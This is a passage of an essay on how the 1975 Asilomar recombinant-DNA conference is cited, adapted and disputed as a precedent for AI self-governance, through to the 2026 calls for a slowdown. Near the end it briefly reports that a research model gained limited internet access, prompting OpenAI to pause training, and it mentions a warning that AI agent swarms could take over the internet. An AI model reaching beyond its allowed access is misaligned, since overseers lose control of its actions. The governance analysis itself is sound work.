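If what Berg said about Congress in the 2011 interview was even partly right, commerce helped prevent a law that would have bound companies as well as universities. He was pleased with the outcome because he had expected a ban, and the public lost little, since the danger turned out to be small. But in his telling, legislators changed their minds because of money, not because the work had been proved safe. The same pressure could have stopped them from regulating something that really was dangerous. Berg's story about Genentech therefore fits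 his warning that action can come too late.

Yi thinks that the push for private ownership and deregulation also contributed to the loosening of NIH's guidelines. There were good scientific reasons to loosen them. Biologists had found, for example, that genes from higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so such genes were less likely to work in bacteria. Scientific evidence and commercial interest both favoured weaker rules after 1977, so we cannot tell from this history which would have prevailed if the evidence had pointed to a serious hazard.

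## How do writers on AI governance apply or dispute the lesson?

Nobody knows how the biologists would have behaved if recombinant DNA had turned out to be dangerous, so people who worry about AI have had to guess. Some want to repeat Asilomar, while others think it depended on scientists who did not work for companies, or that it was a poor way to make policy even in 1975.

### A second Asilomar

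In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and academics to a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre. According to Quartz, the organisers chose the place deliberately. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles, called the Asilomar AI Principles. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute cited the principles in an open letter and asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, so that the laboratories and outside experts could work out safety protocols. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

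The institute borrowed both the setting and the idea of a moratorium, but reversed their order. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that the biologists paused first, to allow time to discuss the hazards, whereas the call for an AI pause came years after the principles.

The AI principles are also much vaguer than the biologists' rules. One calls for a "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers, and Blue and Hogan ask what would make an exchange healthy. The 1975 statement specified what kind of laboratory and host a researcher should use to put SV40's DNA into bacteria, but the AI principles give a company no comparable way to decide whether to start a particular training run. Quartz concluded in 2023 that AI still needed an industry-wide agreement on which research was hazardous and how to limit it.

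The 2023 letter did set a threshold, but the companies kept going, and development seemed to speed up, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company. The 1974 moratorium had no penalty either, yet biologists observed it. One likely reason is that Berg's committee asked for much less. It asked biologists to postpone two types of experiment, while the letter asked AI companies to postpone their next main product.

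### Smaller claims for the precedent

Other writers cite Asilomar in support of a more modest claim, without wanting to repeat the conference. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) worried about a split in AI policy between people who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who focus on more advanced future systems. They looked at how other fields had fared. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to get politicians engaged. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. Stix and Maas count Asilomar among the successes because the field came together to set shared standards and discussed them openly.

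Stix and Maas argue that experts should present a united front to policymakers, which is different from leaving the rules to AI companies. They propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for agreement on what to do among people who disagree about the underlying theory. Asilomar is a good example, perhaps better than they realised, since biologists who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree on filters and weakened bacteria. They also credit Asilomar with encouraging open discussion of social issues, but it is a worse example of that because the organisers kept most of those issues off the agenda.

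*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Berg's 2008 essay, which contains his warning, but does so to argue that careful controls need not sacrifice scientific progress. Its evidence is decades of recombinant DNA research without a documented public health incident. That record suggests that research could progress under the controls, but it is poor evidence that they prevented any harm, since the danger turned out to be small.

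*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) uses Asilomar, along with the early internet, to argue for combining industry guidelines with targeted laws. But Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, and NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. The paper also credits "government observers and ethicists" with helping to write the rules, which makes the process sound broader than it was.

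*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the most ambitious use of the precedent. It proposes restricting research that advances AI capabilities, and possibly research into other approaches to AI that might lead to superintelligence. It cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions when they face a new threat they are not sure they can contain. The biologists did accept some prohibitions, including a ban on cloning toxin genes. But they gave up a few experiments in return for permission to do nearly all the others, whereas under this agreement, many AI researchers would have to give up their main line of work.

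### Who employs the researchers

Quartz drew a contrast that Berg's essay invites, between the biologists, most of whom worked in public institutions, and AI scientists, most of whom work for private companies. A handful of those companies drive generative AI, and they keep secrets. OpenAI, for example, declined to explain how it had trained GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Quartz also compared Berg's committee to Geoffrey Hinton, a leading computer scientist who left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. The comparison is apt, but it also illustrates the problem with relying on company scientists to speak out, because Berg could say what he thought without leaving Stanford.

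The Harvard International Review article makes the same contrast in very similar words, including the remark about GPT-4, so the two pieces are one argument. The Harvard article adds that companies can use patents against each other, which makes it harder for them to collaborate on rules. It also objects that the biologists had an "ulterior motive" of making government oversight seem less necessary.

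The Harvard International Review article supports strong government regulation and public scrutiny, though not a complete pause, while the Quartz article ends by calling biotechnology a model to which AI could aspire. Neither considers how biotechnology companies behaved once the guidelines existed, and that behavior complicates any simple claim that private employment makes scientists irresponsible. Their argument better explains why agreement on new rules would be difficult.

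An opinion article in Fortune (2024) draws almost the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that scientists should design the guardrails for AI because governments and businesses are most likely to misuse the technology, for example in surveillance and warfare. It cites Asilomar and the Pugwash meetings, where scientists discussed how to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. This proposal is harder to apply because many of the people who best understand the most capable AI models work for the companies that sell them.

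### Experts without the public

Blue and Hogan think the Asilomar model was wrong from the start. Like other critics, including the science policy scholar Ben Hurlbut, they argue that it "gets democracy wrong" because technical experts decide what counts as a problem and the public can only react.

Blue and Hogan argue that the 2017 meeting repeated this fault. Attendance was by invitation, and although the institute published the talks, nobody outside could shape the agenda. Several well-known critics of the AI industry, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. Blue and Hogan also say that the organisers and their backers had financial interests in AI, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the original conference.

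For this last point they cite Berg's warning, which they summarize as saying that the model fails "if industry interests are at play". That is stronger than what he wrote. Berg worried about corporate scientists dominating a field, and Eli Lilly and Merck had people at Asilomar in 1975. If any industry interest could make such a meeting fail, Asilomar should have failed too.

Their two objections are also in some tension. Berg's warning implies that scientists can govern themselves well if they act before companies take over. But if the model was undemocratic even in 1975, moving AI research back into universities would not fix it. Blue and Hogan's proposals follow from the democratic objection. They want regulators to have more power to halt harmful uses, AI's profits to be shared more widely, and the public to debate what the technology is for. They also warn that public engagement can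 become a formality.

Berg moved some way in this direction. According to Blue and Hogan, he was instrumental in organising a 2015 workshop on editing the human germline, meaning genetic changes that children would inherit. It followed the Asilomar style but paid more attention to dialogue with ethicists. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genomes of human embryos anyway, so a more inclusive discussion among experts evidently did not solve the problem of enforcement.

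Cambridge's temporary ban of 1976 and the citizens' review board that followed are a better precedent for the critics. In *America in a Test Tube 7*, a Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan, Belizovsky (2026) presents this as a lesson for AI and argues that innovation, safety and democracy need not conflict. But Cambridge could act because the laboratories were in the city. A city that stopped a company from training a model might only send the work elsewhere.

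Blue and Hogan also complain that the AI principles directed attention away from present harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, and toward speculative dangers in the distant future. People can still reasonably disagree about which harms deserve more attention, but the description "distant" quickly became outdated. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

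### Would the scientists have stopped?

The most careful test of the comparison is still Grace's 2015 study. She read published histories, interviewed biologists, and asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell what made work on AI safety look unpromising. She drew six features from that conversation and checked whether the efforts around Asilomar had shared them. If those efforts had succeeded despite sharing them, the features would be less of a reason for pessimism about AI.

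| Feature | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | AI, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the risk | New organisms, but fairly familiar kinds of harm | Greater, with possibilities such as government by non-humans |
| Concern among leading scientists | Many raised the alarm, though some disagreed | Weaker; AI researchers rarely led the work |
| Complexity of the prediction | High; the arguments were speculative | About the same |
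| Value of the precautions if there was no danger | Low, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed; some of the research would be useful anyway |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | Limited, since nobody could recall an escaped organism | Also limited |
| Time until the expected danger | Very short; scientists were already planning the experiments | Fifteen years or more |

By Grace's criteria, Asilomar is a closer parallel to AI today than when she wrote, because two of the biggest differences have narrowed. People who build AI now lead many of the warnings, and Amodei was talking about a timescale of months.

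Grace's findings about whether Asilomar worked are less encouraging. She thinks that if the danger had been real, the scientists' precautions would have helped somewhat, but how much would depend on the kind of accident. If organisms escape about once a month and the precautions halve the chance, they halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but they delay the escape of one that could destroy civilisation by only about a month.

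Grace also asked what would have happened if the experiments had looked more dangerous. The scientists could have moved some of them to a higher level of containment and ruled out a few more. She doubted that they would have closed down a large part of the field without strong evidence, based only on a shared sense of moderate risk to the public. Many of them wanted to avoid outside regulation and get on with their experiments, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever constrain science. She concluded only that their success was far from obvious. The moratorium does not show that they would have succeeded, because a short delay to a few experiments is a small sacrifice compared with closing down a large part of the field.

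This is the most important limit on the precedent, especially for anyone who wants AI companies to stop for a long time. MIRI, which published the study, noted that nobody had independently vetted the conclusions and that Grace had left open whether avoiding regulation was good for society.

Asilomar is a single case, so it can't show how often self-governance succeeds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for historical examples that resembled AI development and found only six. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, credentialed scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported it, and the government looked ready to step in. The study defines self-governance as private actors coordinating with minimal government involvement. Asilomar fits only loosely, since NIH, a government agency,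 issued the 1976 guidelines and enforced them through its funding.

In 2003, Martin Rees doubted that a consensus like Asilomar's could be repeated, partly because of the size of the field and partly because of competition. Although the AI field is enormous, only a few companies build the most capable models, so a useful agreement might need fewer parties than there were people at Asilomar. However, those companies are competing intensely, which may make agreement harder.

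### The appeals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. On 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly said they agreed, Isaac (2026) reported for the *New York Times* in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Amodei also asked for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules.

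Berg wrote his conditions for success with biology in mind, so applying them to these events takes judgement. Insiders have clearly raised the alarm. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that such strong consensus among bitter rivals was a warning people should heed.

The trust that Berg expected to follow is less certain, at least for the executives. A slowdown that applied to everyone might also suit the companies already ahead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, suggested the call might be a "strategic retreat". Critics had similar suspicions about the biologists, but the biologists could point to experiments they had put off.

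People in AI have sacrificed less. The July letter did not ask any company to slow down at that point. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision the Center for AI Safety criticized in a November statement, as The Next Web reported.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without a live internet connection. This is containment in much the same sense as in 1975, and it suggests that at least part of the problem is technical enough for engineers to work on, as Berg thought it had to be. But this eleven-day pause was closer to what Berg did in 1971 than to the moratorium, because OpenAI's rivals could carry on. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement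 on safety* (2026) is also about the difficulty of turning agreement into practice.

Berg advised scientists to work out regulation with the public, but the public has had little part in any of this. Over five weeks in June and July, the chief executives of the three leading American AI companies published proposals that Tech Policy Press said amounted to a governance regime. Tech Policy Press complained that the United States was building its AI governance with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

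Attitudes to government have changed most since Asilomar. Its organisers wanted to show that scientists could manage without legislation. The employees who signed the July letter asked the US government to act, and Amodei asked for outside checks on AI companies, including his own. They share Berg's willingness to speak up, but they are not proposing self-governance as he practised it.

They have good reason not to, since AI has no equivalent of NIH. Baltimore told Grace that NIH provided more than 90 percent of the research money at the time, so almost every academic biologist had to take its rules seriously. The leading AI companies don't depend on a public funder, and Fortune described them as under "enormous commercial pressure" to build larger and more capable models.

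Some writers are looking for another source of leverage. RAND compared how governments and others had managed earlier technologies, and one relevant difference it identified was whether a technology has physical assets that someone can control. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes computing power as that asset, because advanced AI systems need a great deal of it, while algorithms and data are easy to copy. It accepts Asilomar as a precedent for self-regulation but argues that AI could produce dangerous knowledge too quickly for anyone to take it back. Control over computing power could do some of what NIH's grants did, but someone outside the AI companies would probably have to exercise it.
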